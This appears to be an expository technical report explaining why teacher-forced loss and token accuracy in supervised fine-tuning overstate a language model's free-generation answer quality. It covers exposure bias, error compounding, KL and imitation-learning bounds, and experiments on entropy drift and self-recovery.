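# Why supervised fine-tuning scores overstate how well a language model answers on its own

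## How supervised fine-tuning trains and scores a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the further training of a pretrained language model on prompts paired with reference answers. It turns a model that has learned to continue general text into one that answers questions or keeps to a required format. Developers track its progress with scores that measure how well the model predicts each piece of a reference answer when given all the earlier pieces. In use, the model has no reference answer and must continue from what it has written itself. This makes prediction harder, so a model can score well in training and still answer badly. Researchers have argued since at least 2015 about how much this matters.

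### Tokens and the chain rule

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, numerals or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given any text, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example of "So long and thanks for", where the model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write text, a program picks one token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. If it picks "all", the most likely next token is "the", at 0.77. Models in which each output becomes part of the next input are called autoregressive.

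Next-token probabilities are enough to fix the probability of a whole answer. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of an answer, and $y_{<t}$ for the prefix, meaning the tokens of the answer that come before position $t$. The chain rule of probability then gives

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. This is an identity and involves no approximation. Any distribution over answers factors like this.

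### The objective and the scores

SFT looks for the weights that make the reference answers as probable as possible, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns it into something to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for a widely used open-source training tool, gives the same formula, with the prompt included in the earlier tokens. When the data come as separate prompts and answers, the tool by default counts only the answer tokens in the loss. Pretraining uses the same kind of loss, and *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes SFT as continuing with it on a smaller, curated set of demonstrations.

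Developers watch the per-token loss, which is $\mathcal{L}$ divided by the number of tokens. It is also called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood (NLL), and on held-out data it is called the validation loss. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A loss of 0 would mean the model gave every reference token probability 1.

Perplexity is $e$ raised to the per-token loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. What counts as low depends on the task. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) reports a perplexity of about 1.1 for a network that writes out the grammatical structure of sentences, and about 7 for one that captions images. Some of the captioning network's loss comes from the variety of the data, because a picture can have many good captions while a sentence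 usually has one correct parse.

Token accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of reference tokens that match the model's top prediction. A match counts the same whether the model gave the token a probability of 0.4 or 0.99.

The program computes all of these scores with teacher forcing. At every step, it feeds the model the reference answer up to that point, regardless of what the model would have written, so the model doesn't have to generate any answers.

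### One answer, followed both ways

Consider the prompt "A box holds 12 pens. Tom buys 3 boxes and gives away 6 pens. How many are left?" The reference answer is "36 − 6 = 30", counted here as five tokens. A model that is weak at multiplication might assign a probability of 0.45 to "38" as the first token and only 0.30 to "36" (these numbers are invented). The right-hand columns show free generation, in which the model predicts each token from the prompt and the tokens it has already generated. Here the program always picks the most probable token.

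| Step | Prefix under teacher forcing | Top prediction | Probability of the reference token | Prefix in free generation | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | 38 | 0.30 for "36" | (empty) | 38 |
| 2 | 36 | − | 0.95 for "−" | 38 | − |
| 3 | 36 − | 6 | 0.98 for "6" | 38 − | 6 |
| 4 | 36 − 6 | = | 0.99 for "=" | 38 − 6 | = |
| 5 | 36 − 6 = | 30 | 0.97 for "30" | 38 − 6 = | 32 |

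Teacher forcing penalizes the wrong "38" only once. The program records the penalty, discards the "38" and supplies "36" for step 2, and the model predicts the remaining four tokens correctly. The resulting scores are respectable. Token accuracy is four out of five, or 80%. The per-token loss is (1.204 + 0.051 + 0.020 + 0.010 + 0.030) / 5, about 0.26 nats, which gives a perplexity of 1.30.

In free generation, the "38" stays. The subtraction that follows is correct, but the answer is wrong. Whole-answer quality is whether a freely generated answer is correct or good by the task's standard, so here it is zero.

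Teacher forcing gives the correct probability for the reference answer. The five probabilities in the table multiply to 0.27, which is exactly the chance that the model would write that answer word for word if the program drew each token at random according to its probability. The loss does not cover the answers that make up the other 73%. Some of those may be correct answers in different words, and some begin with "38", but no term in the loss for this example contains the prefix "38 −", so the loss gives no information about what the model would write after it.

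### What "overstates" means

The example contains two separate overstatements.

The first is the developer's overestimate of whole-answer quality. A developer who sees 80% token accuracy or a loss of 0.26 expects answers of about that standard, which is too high.

In effect, the model also treats its own text as more reliable than it is. If it has written "38" where the correct number is "36", it completes "38 − 6 =" with "32", continuing from the wrong number just as it would from the right one. Every prefix in its fine-tuning data came from a reference answer, and the loss does not reward the model for giving less weight to a prefix that might be wrong.

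Either can occur alone. A developer who ignores the loss and grades generated answers doesn't overestimate the model, but the model will still build on its "38". And someone can misread a score per token as a score per answer even on a task where one mistake doesn't affect the next token.

A perfect next-token predictor would show no gap. Suppose the model's next-token probabilities are the true ones for every prompt and every prefix that can occur in the data. Its first token then has the same distribution as the first tokens of reference answers. That token forms a prefix that could occur in the data, so the second token also has the right distribution, and so on to the end of the answer. Freely generated answers would be indistinguishable from reference answers, and so no better than them. The loss would still not be zero, because the data varies in the way the captioning example showed.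 *Generalization in Generation* (Schmidt, 2019) makes this point in response to the stronger criticisms of teacher forcing, arguing that a model with enough capacity can match the training distribution even when trained this way. Schmidt attributes the problem to a failure to generalise, judged by some standard other than likelihood that critics usually leave unstated.

That seems right, but no real model is perfect. We still need to know how a model's imperfections affect its output once its own text is the input.

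### Why train this way at all

Training uses the reference prefix partly because the mathematics requires it. In the objective, $y$ is the reference answer, so the prefix before each token also comes from the reference. Schmidt notes that authors rarely mention that teacher forcing simply follows from combining maximum likelihood with the chain rule.

Teacher forcing also saves a lot of time, because the program has every prefix before it starts. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, can then compute the predictions for all positions in one pass, with a mask that stops each position from drawing on later tokens. The five predictions on the left of the table take one pass, while the five on the right take five, run one after another. This slows reinforcement learning, where the model has to write its own answers during training. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement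 Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's record of training runs on one or a few GPUs, reports that generation takes the large majority of the time in each training step, while scoring the finished text needs a single forward pass.

Another reason is that the dataset gives the right next token only for its own prefixes. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) gives an example. Suppose the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk". The fifth word of the reference is "walk", so a program that fed in the model's prefix but kept the reference target would train the model to write "I took a walk walk".

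Teacher forcing also makes training more stable. Bengio and colleagues trained a captioning network entirely on its own sampled words, and it scored 11.2 on BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human captions, while the teacher-forced network scored 28.8. Their parser, trained the same way, often produced output that was not a valid tree. An untrained model's samples are close to random, so early in training there is little to learn from them. Training is harder still for recurrent networks, which carry a running state from one step to the next. Hess, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics*, describe how gradients explode when these networks learn chaotic systems, because trajectories that start close together diverge exponentially. Feeding in the observed values keeps pulling the network back to the recorded path. A transformer has no such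 running state, so this reason for teacher forcing matters less for SFT than it did for the recurrent networks where the method began.

### Where the terms come from

The usual citation for teacher forcing is Williams and Zipser (1989), *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*. In a passage reproduced in Machine Learning Mastery's *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?*, they describe it as an existing technique, "frequently used in dynamical supervised learning tasks". The name was already in use before their article appeared. *Learning State Space Trajectories in Recurrent Neural Networks*, a technical report by Pearlmutter dated December 31, 1988, credits them with a teacher forcing technique that "radically improves learning time". In discussing the technique, Pearlmutter mentions no drawback at test time.

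In June 2015, Bengio and colleagues described this discrepancy between training and use without naming it. When an early mistake goes back in as input, the network may enter a state that it never encountered in training. Their remedy, scheduled sampling, gradually replaces reference tokens with the model's own during training. In November, Ranzato and colleagues named the problem exposure bias, because the model is "only exposed to the training data distribution, instead of its own predictions". They also identified a second defect, quoted less often, which is that training scores single words even though people judge the output as a whole text.

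Writers have used the terms loosely ever since. Schmidt complains that they use "teacher forcing" and "exposure bias" interchangeably, although teacher forcing is the cause and exposure bias is the symptom, if there is any effect. In this report, exposure bias means any harm that results because a model trained only on reference prefixes must continue from its own.

The 2015 work by Bengio and colleagues also includes an early measurement of how much the two kinds of score can differ. They trained networks to label each short frame of a speech recording. The teacher-forced network got 15.0% of frames wrong when given the true previous label and 46.0% when it had to rely on its own labels. A network trained only on its own predictions got 34.6% and 35.8% wrong, so the teacher-forced network had less than half its error rate on the training measure but was clearly worse in use. These numbers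 are a poor guide to language models because the same speech label tends to repeat for several frames in a row, which makes the true previous label an unusually strong hint. Bengio and colleagues attribute the result to this feature of the data. The two error rates also come from different sets of recordings.

### A training log from 2026

The scores a developer sees by default are still teacher-forced. Hugging Face's trainer records metrics such as loss and mean token accuracy, and it computes none of them from answers the model generates.

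Verma reports one such run, which trained for 313 steps on a few hundred worked solutions. The loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307, which lowered perplexity from about 3.6 to about 1.4, and token accuracy rose from 75.4% to 93.3%. The model already predicted three quarters of the reference tokens correctly at the start, so the improvement is much smaller than the 93.3% figure alone suggests.

Verma presents this as a healthy run, and it does show that the data and the training code work. But the checklist printed beside it has a row for free generation, where a pass means some correct outputs and a fail means "only teacher-forced success". Verma says that people skip this row, and warns that a falling loss can hide a model that generates garbage on its own. The record gives no free-generation accuracy for this run, so we can't tell how well the model answered; a good model or a poor one could have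 scored 93.3%. In a later chapter, on a model that counts objects in pictures, Verma writes that SFT certifies that a model "can continue," not that it "can produce".

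## How small token errors add up over a whole answer

A 200-token answer gives a model 200 chances to go wrong, while token accuracy and per-token loss describe an average token. Estimates of whole-answer accuracy calculated from these measures depend heavily on what one assumes about the errors.

### One right answer and no way back

Suppose that only one answer is right, that the model gets each token wrong with probability $e$ when everything before it is right, and that nothing later can repair a wrong token. The model succeeds only if it gets all $T$ tokens right, so

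$$P(\text{success}) = (1-e)^T.$$

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, calculate that a model with a 1% error rate per token has roughly a 13% chance of producing a 200-token answer without an error. By the same formula, a model needs a per-token accuracy of $0.9^{1/500}$, or about 99.98%, to get 90% of 500-token answers right. That allows one error in roughly 4,700 tokens.

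Taking logarithms gives the length a model can manage. If $p = 1-e$ is the accuracy per step and $s$ is the success rate we want, the longest workable task has

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this the horizon length.

| Accuracy per token | Length at 50% success | Length at 90% success | Success over 500 tokens |
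|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 61% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 95% |

When per-step accuracy is already high, a small gain greatly increases the length of task a model can complete. Raising accuracy from 80% to 81% moves the 50% horizon, the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing without error, from 3.1 to 3.3. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but makes the horizon ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues use this to explain why progress can look slow on tests with short answers while the length of task that models complete keeps doubling. Each doubling requires only halving the remaining error, so the gain in accuracy gets smaller each time.

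### Where the assumptions fail

For any single prompt, the chain rule makes the product exact even if token errors are not independent, as long as each token has its own error rate $e_t$ after a correct prefix. The doubtful assumption is that every token of every answer has the same rate. Suppose the average is still 1% over 200 tokens, but half the prompts are easy and have no errors, while the other half have a 2% error rate. The model then gets all of the easy half right and about 2% of the hard half, or 51% overall. The formula gives 13% because it spreads the errors evenly over all the answers. If the rate rises as an answer goes on, fewer answers are correct than if it had stayed at its starting value. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step does fall during long tasks.

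The assumption that every error is fatal matters even more. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) proposes replacing it with a two-state account, in which the model is either on track or off track and can recover at each step. If the model goes off track with probability $e$ and returns with probability $r$, its chance of being on track settles at $r/(e+r)$ instead of falling to zero. With $e$ at 1% and a hypothetical $r$ of 5%, that chance is about 83%, and it settles there within 200 tokens. This figure is right for a calculation in which only the final answer counts, but not for a legal contract, where good text later on doesn't fix a bad clause.

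The formula also assumes that there is only one valid answer. The training log described earlier ended with a token accuracy of 93.3% on worked solutions. With an error rate of 6.7%, the formula gives a 200-token solution about one chance in a million of containing no errors. That may be a fair estimate of the chance of reproducing the reference word for word, but it is useless as an estimate of the chance of solving the problem, because many of the "errors" are just other ways of saying the same thing.

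### LeCun's argument and the replies

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the formula famous by using it to argue against generating text one token at a time. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) defines $e$ as the probability that a token takes the model outside the set of correct answers. He concludes on a slide that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He repeated the argument at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to the trade news site PPC Land.

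This version allows for many right answers. All possible token sequences form a tree, and the correct ones form a smaller tree inside it. Once an answer leaves the smaller tree, it can't return, because that tree contains every prefix from which a correct answer is still possible. The algebra therefore holds by definition. But if a correct answer may contain a slip followed by a correction, the slip stays inside the smaller tree, and $e$ counts only tokens that make a correct answer impossible. Neither validation loss nor token accuracy measures that rate, and the algebra doesn't show that it is constant.

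In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun conceded that independence is a strong assumption, as *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts. Fridman asked whether the process might correct itself, which is also the main reply in the forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*. One commenter points out that a model reasoning in writing can notice a wrong answer and revise it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. Razied, who defends LeCun in the thread, answers that a model trained by pure imitation has seen few of its own mistakes being corrected, and that a dataset covering them would be far larger than the internet. The post's author doubts that the dataset would need to be so large, since a model that corrects small deviations never reaches the big ones.

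The commenter's example refutes the claim that errors can only accumulate, but experiments are needed to find out how often a given model detects its mistakes.

Bachmann and Nagarajan instead reply that a model that compounds errors may still predict the next token accurately, and that a program wrapped around it could check each step and go back when one fails. (They worry more about a separate problem, cases where training never produces an accurate predictor.) Miranda wants to test whether models combined with such a checker, for instance one that verifies mathematical proofs, still follow the $(1-e)^T$ curve. They might not. If a checker catches every bad step and allows one retry, and the retry fails independently 1% of the time, the error rate per step drops from 1% to 0.01%, and the chance of success over 200 steps rises from 13% to 98%. Such checkers exist for proofs and, to a lesser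 extent, for code, but not for most prose.

The argument therefore doesn't prove that language models can't write long correct answers. But to stay equally reliable over answers ten times as long, a model must still cut its rate of unrepaired errors to about a tenth.

### The exact relation between loss and whole answers

The formula uses an error rate, but a developer measures a loss. An exact relation connects the loss to whole answers, and it requires none of the assumptions above.

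Let $P$ be the distribution of reference answers to a prompt and $Q$ the model's distribution. The KL divergence between them is the average, over reference answers, of $\ln P(y) - \ln Q(y)$. It is zero only if the two are identical. Both probabilities factor by the chain rule, so the difference of logarithms splits into one term per token:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim P}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big) \Big].$$

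The prefixes on the right come from $P$, as in teacher forcing. By this measure, the teacher-forced loss accounts for the whole distance between the model's answers and the reference answers, without generating anything. But the loss is usually divided by the number of tokens, so recovering the distance between whole answers means multiplying the excess loss (the part above the lowest possible value) by the length again. An excess of 0.001 nats per token is hard to see on a loss curve, but over 500 tokens it adds up to 0.5 nats.

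Pinsker's inequality turns nats into probabilities. It bounds the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)}.$$

If the total excess is 0.5 nats, the probability of any event can differ by at most 0.5 between the model's answers and the reference answers. So if 95% of the reference answers are correct, the inequality guarantees only that at least 45% of the model's are. At an excess of 0.004 nats per token, a 500-token answer has a total excess of 2 nats. The bound is then 1, and the inequality guarantees nothing. Lowering the bound to 0.05 at this length would require an excess of 0.00001 nats per token.

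These are worst cases, and the same 0.5 nats can make many answers wrong or none. If there is only one right answer, an excess of 0.001 nats per token means an error rate of about 0.1% per token, and the model gets the whole answer right with probability $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%, which is close to the worst case. Now suppose that at each token the reference answers use two synonyms equally often, while the model uses one of them 52.2% of the time. The excess is again 0.001 nats per token, but the model's answers are as correct as the reference answers.

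The same distinction applies to Razied's second defence of LeCun. Razied uses a KL divergence taken in the opposite direction to argue that, as a model's text gets longer, it becomes exponentially less probable as human writing. The post accepts the mathematics but replies that we want text that makes sense, and text can make sense even when it is statistically unlike the data.

The guarantees above also hold only for answers drawn at random from the model's own probabilities. They don't cover a program that always takes the most probable token, because that produces a different distribution of answers.

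### Why the excess can't be read off a loss curve

This analysis would be more useful if developers knew the excess, but they know only the loss, which is the excess plus the entropy of the data, a floor set by the variety of the reference answers. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) defines the error at each step as a KL divergence on reference prefixes, so that a perfect model scores zero, and finds that held-out loss equals this error plus a constant that nobody knows for real text.

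The final loss in the training log is 0.307 nats per token. If the floor is 0.300, the excess is 0.007 nats per token, or 3.5 nats over 500 tokens. If the floor is 0.100, the excess over 500 tokens is more than 100 nats. Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound in either case, but the two models may behave very differently, even though their loss curves would look the same. Comparisons between models tested on the same data are more reliable, because the models share the same floor and it cancels. If their losses differ by 0.005 nats per token, the lower-loss model's distribution over 500-token answers is 2.5 nats closer to the data.

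### The chance of leaving and the cost of having left

The KL identity describes only how far apart the two distributions are. Research on imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert's demonstrations, also examines how much departing from the expert's behaviour worsens the results. SFT is a form of behaviour cloning, the simplest imitation learning method. The prompt and prefix form the state, the next token is the action, and the reference answers are the demonstrations.

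The chance of leaving the expert's path grows at most in proportion to length. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average total variation distance between the model's next-token distribution and the reference one, on reference prefixes. Imagine a writer who takes the first $k$ tokens from the reference process and lets the model finish. With $k = T$ the result is a reference answer, and with $k = 0$ it is a freely generated one. Reducing $k$ by one changes the source of a single token, and that token still follows a reference prefix. The model writes everything after it in both cases, so the change can't move the distribution of whole answers by more than the distance at that one token. Adding up all $T$ changes gives

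$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) \le T\varepsilon.$$

Mathematicians call this a telescoping argument. It doesn't depend on how badly the model performs after a mistake, because the first mistake always follows a reference prefix, where $\varepsilon$ applies.

When errors add up token by token and a departure spoils every later token, the damage depends on how much of the answer was left. With a 0.1% chance of departure at each token and no recovery, a 100-token answer has a 9.5% chance of a departure and an expected 4.9 bad tokens. At 200 tokens, the chance roughly doubles to 18%, while the expected number of bad tokens nearly quadruples to 18.8.

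Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the general result for behaviour cloning, a bound on the extra cost that grows with the square of the length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon,$$

where $J$ is the total cost over $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, $\pi$ is the learner and $\pi^*$ the expert. Here $\varepsilon$ is the learner's rate of disagreement with the expert in states that the expert visits. The bound is tight, meaning that some tasks really do get this bad. Ross and colleagues cite a formula by Kääriäinen for the expected number of mistakes in one such sequence task. It fits, for example, a model that has to keep copying the previous binary digit and slips with probability $\varepsilon$,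 so that one slip makes every later digit wrong until another slip flips it back. At a 1% error rate over 200 digits, teacher forcing would record two errors on average. In free generation, the formula gives about 76.

Errors add up more slowly when mistakes are easy to undo. Ross and colleagues show that the total extra loss is at most $uT\varepsilon$ when a single wrong action adds no more than $u$, assuming that the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, $u$ stays small at any length. But $\varepsilon$ here is the error rate in states that the learner reaches by itself, which teacher forcing doesn't measure. Ross and colleagues propose training on those states, with the expert supplying the right action for each. However, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, a learner who can question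 the expert does no better than one who only has the demonstrations.

The quadratic rate applies to a sum of errors over steps, as Arora and colleagues use it, but recent work sometimes applies it to the wrong quantity. *Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training small models on the reasoning of large ones, states that the total variation distance between whole answers grows with the square of their length in the worst case. This is wrong because total variation never exceeds 1, and under the paper's own assumption about the error per step, the telescoping argument gives a linear bound. The paper's proof adds up distances over the small model's own prefixes, where the assumption doesn't bound them. Adding them up over the large model's prefixes avoids the problem.

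The linear bound therefore applies to a maths answer that is either right or wrong. The quadratic bound applies to the number of faults in a long text, though the share of the text that is faulty still grows only linearly with length.

### When length need not matter

Both bounds take $\varepsilon$ as given and ask what happens as $T$ grows. In practice $\varepsilon$ comes from training, and it may be smaller for longer answers. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that with the loss used in SFT it can shrink fast enough to cancel the effect of length. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, their guarantee is

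$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R \cdot \frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

In this formula, $J$ is a reward, so higher is better. $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models that training chooses among, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The formula doesn't include answer length, so if $R$ is 1 and the logarithm is 100, 16,000 demonstrations keep the shortfall within 5 percentage points whether the answers have 50 tokens or 5,000.

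The proof counts an answer as wrong if it departs from the expert's at any point. Until the first departure, learner and expert are in the same state, so it doesn't matter which one generates the answer. Training then limits the chance of any departure in a whole answer. If this chance stays fixed as answers get longer, the average chance of a first departure at each token must fall. In the simple model, this means $e$ is proportional to $1/T$. For example, if $e = 0.1/T$, the chance of an answer with no errors is $(1 - 0.1/T)^T$, which is about 90% for any length. Such a fall in $e$ is plausible because a longer demonstration also contains more tokens to learn from.

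The guarantee depends on three conditions. The total reward must not grow with length, which is true of a single grade for the whole answer. The model must use the same weights at every position, as transformers do, because otherwise each position has to be learned separately. And one of the candidate models must match the expert exactly. Reference answers written in varied language also weaken the guarantee. For an expert who acts partly at random, the shortfall falls with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many answers. Even then, the formula doesn't include length as long as the total reward is bounded.

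Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. The learner's shortfall did not grow as the tasks got longer, and in the game it shrank slightly. In simplified experiments on text generation, performance was largely independent of length, though they call those results "more nuanced". The formula gives no usable number for a large language model, because billions of weights have so many possible settings that the logarithm of their count is enormous. It is still useful because it shows that teacher forcing alone doesn't make errors compound.

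### When no available model fits the data

The condition most likely to fail is that one of the candidates matches the expert exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when none does. It measures the gap between whole-answer distributions with the squared Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that don't overlap. In some cases the best available model is within $\varepsilon^2$ of the data, yet maximum likelihood picks one whose distance grows like $\varepsilon^2 T$ until it reaches a constant. More data doesn't help, because the worse model has the lower expected loss.

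Suppose, for example, that 99% of the reference answers contain no emoji and 1% contain nothing else. Suppose also that the available models can't use the prefix and can only set a single emoji rate for all tokens, no lower than 1 in 10,000. At the lowest rate, 95% of 500-token answers would contain no emoji, but the model would have a very high loss on the all-emoji answers. Maximum likelihood instead sets the rate to the overall average of 1%, which gives a better per-token loss but far worse answers, since only 0.7% of them would contain no emoji.

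A transformer would handle this example correctly, since it can identify from the prefix which kind of answer it is in. Rohatgi and colleagues show that better training could, in principle, avoid such failures in general, because the data contain enough information to get within a constant factor of the best model's error at any length. But the method that achieves this is impractical to compute, and they prove that with any objective that sums a loss over tokens, the error can exceed the best model's by a factor proportional to length in the worst case. For a simplified class of language models, they also show that no efficient algorithm can do much better, given a standard assumption from cryptography.

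How far this applies to SFT depends on which model is trained on which data. Rohatgi and colleagues say the mismatch may arise when a weaker student is trained on a powerful teacher's output, as when a small model is fine-tuned on a larger one's answers. The small model may be unable to reproduce the longer chains of reasoning, and in that case the guarantee of Foster and colleagues no longer rules out an effect of length.

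## What happens when a model continues from its own text

Errors add up over a long answer even if a model's error rate never changes. The exposure bias hypothesis is that the rate also rises, because a model predicts less well after its own text than after reference text. If so, one mistake makes the next more likely.

The pens problem shows only the weaker effect, because the model subtracted correctly from its wrong "38". If the wrong number had also caused it to subtract incorrectly and write "31", its predictions would have become worse, and no teacher-forced score would have reflected the change.

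### Swapping the prefix

The test for this changes the prefix and nothing else. An experimenter gives a model a prefix from a reference answer and measures how good its next predictions are, then repeats the measurement with a prefix of the same length that the model wrote. Let $d(y_{<t})$ be the distance between the model's next-token distribution after a prefix and the correct distribution. With $P$ for reference text and $Q$ for the model's own, as before, the quantity of interest is

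$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim Q}\,[\,d(y_{<t})\,]}{\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim P}\,[\,d(y_{<t})\,]}.$$

Teacher forcing measures only the model's error after reference text, which is the denominator of the ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the model predicts equally well after its own text, and a ratio of 1.4 means that its error is 40% larger after its own text.

A dataset of human text has no continuations for prefixes that only the model would write, so researchers can't use it to look up the correct distribution after them. They have used substitutes, such as a large collection of real passages, a second language model, human raters, or a program that computes the next step in a task like arithmetic. Their results depend a good deal on the substitute.

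### Entropy that drifts upward

Measuring the entropy of a model's next-token distribution on its own text does not require correct continuations. Entropy is the average of $-\ln q$ over tokens drawn from the distribution, where $q$ is each token's probability, and it is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. A perfect model would have the same average entropy on its own text as its loss on real text, because the two would be statistically identical.

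Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, compared these two quantities, expressed as perplexities, for four networks and found a gap in all of them. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, perplexity was 23.7 on real text and 61.2 on text it had generated. A transformer trained on news had the smallest gap, with 28.1 on real text and 34.7 on its own. The entropy of the generated text started near the right level and rose as the text got longer.

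They also constructed an example in which a model predicts perfectly, except that at each of $T$ tokens it has a $1/T$ chance of switching permanently to random words. With $T = 500$, this flaw adds at most about 0.002 nats to the per-token loss. In free generation, 63% of the model's texts switch to random words before the end, and on average 37% of the tokens are random. Real models don't have a switch like this, but the example shows that a model can drift severely even when its excess loss is tiny.

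Models much larger than GPT-2 mostly still have this problem with ordinary prose. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) repeated the measurement on four families of pretrained models with up to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 human-written openings for up to 1,024 tokens. Loss on the human continuations stayed flat or fell slightly with position, while entropy on the models' own continuations rose. On Wikipedia passages and short stories, the gap between the two scaled as model size to the power of about −0.05. At that rate, a model a thousand times larger would still have about 70% of the gap. On solutions to programming problems, the exponent was about −0.3, so the same increase in size would cut the gap to roughly an eighth.

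Cao and colleagues suggest that rare tokens cause the difference. In their simplified account, a model's output goes wrong after it generates a token that it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the item at rank $i$ falls as $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of generating such a token after training on $m$ examples shrinks as $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$. Prose has an $\alpha$ close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data barely helps, because there are always new rare items. Their code dataset has an $\alpha$ of 1.5, which gives an exponent of −1/3. The predictions are close to the measurements, but three datasets provide only weak support for the explanation.

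Entropy drift is a symptom and doesn't translate directly into wrong answers. It also depends on drawing every token from the model's full distribution, which few deployed systems do. Lowering the temperature, a setting that makes likely tokens likelier, brings entropy back down but raises the loss on human text. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning also lowers entropy and raises this loss. The largest instruction-tuned models had too little entropy, a condition associated with repetitive text. A developer who fine-tunes a chat model therefore shouldn't expect the upward drift seen in 2019, although the model may still predict badly after its own mistakes.

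### The case for limited harm

In *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019), He, Zhang and colleagues carried out the prefix swap. They trained a transformer and a recurrent network on Wikipedia articles, supplied prefixes taken from real articles or generated by the model, and scored the next 20 tokens. The final version came out in November 2021, and a draft from that April reports the experiments in detail.

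Their simplest score measured how many short word sequences in a continuation also appeared in 10,000 real passages. Real prefixes improved it by only about 1%, and the advantage didn't grow with longer prefixes. The test is lenient because a continuation can be full of common phrases and still be unrelated to what came before.

In a second experiment, He and colleagues avoided the problem by using a large trained model as the source of all "real" text, so that the correct distribution was known. They sampled a training set from it and trained a smaller model on the samples. They could then compute the large model's exact next-token distribution after any prefix, including those the small model had written. The ratio of errors was between 1.00 and 1.03 for prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens, with no upward trend. The ratio rose to almost 1.9 when they shuffled the words of the real prefixes, which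 shows that the test can detect a bad prefix. By this measure, the small model's own text was much closer to real text than to scrambled text.

Human raters found a slightly larger difference. On a scale from 0 to 5, they scored the quality of continuations at 3.61 after 60 real tokens and 3.59 after 60 generated ones. For consistency with the preceding text, the scores were 3.93 and 3.80. Part of the gap in consistency is unavoidable, because it's harder to be consistent with a worse passage.

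He and colleagues also found that a model can partly recover from a bad prefix, which they call self-recovery. They gave the model a shuffled prefix, let it write for a while, and scored only the text that came later. The more the model wrote before the scored text, the less the shuffled prefix reduced its quality. They suggest that this ability prevents errors from accumulating.

In their theoretical argument, He and colleagues say that exposure bias would require a model to overproduce the prefixes after which it predicts badly, and they consider this an unlikely result of maximum likelihood. Suppose real texts begin with A or B equally often, and a model predicts perfectly after B but makes an error of size $d$ after A. Its average error on real prefixes is $0.5d$. If the model begins its own texts with A 90% of the time, its average error on its own prefixes is $0.9d$, so the ratio of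 the two errors is 1.8. However, a model that predicts better after B has probably seen more examples beginning with B, in which case it should also write B more often.

That is plausible for typical text, but language models are known to give substantial probability to loops such as "I don't know. I don't know. I don't know.", which are rare in real text. A model that overproduces loops will often be continuing from a prefix unlike its training data. An average over thousands of samples can also hide a few severe failures, since a ratio of 1.01 might mean slightly worse predictions everywhere or much worse predictions after one prefix in a hundred.

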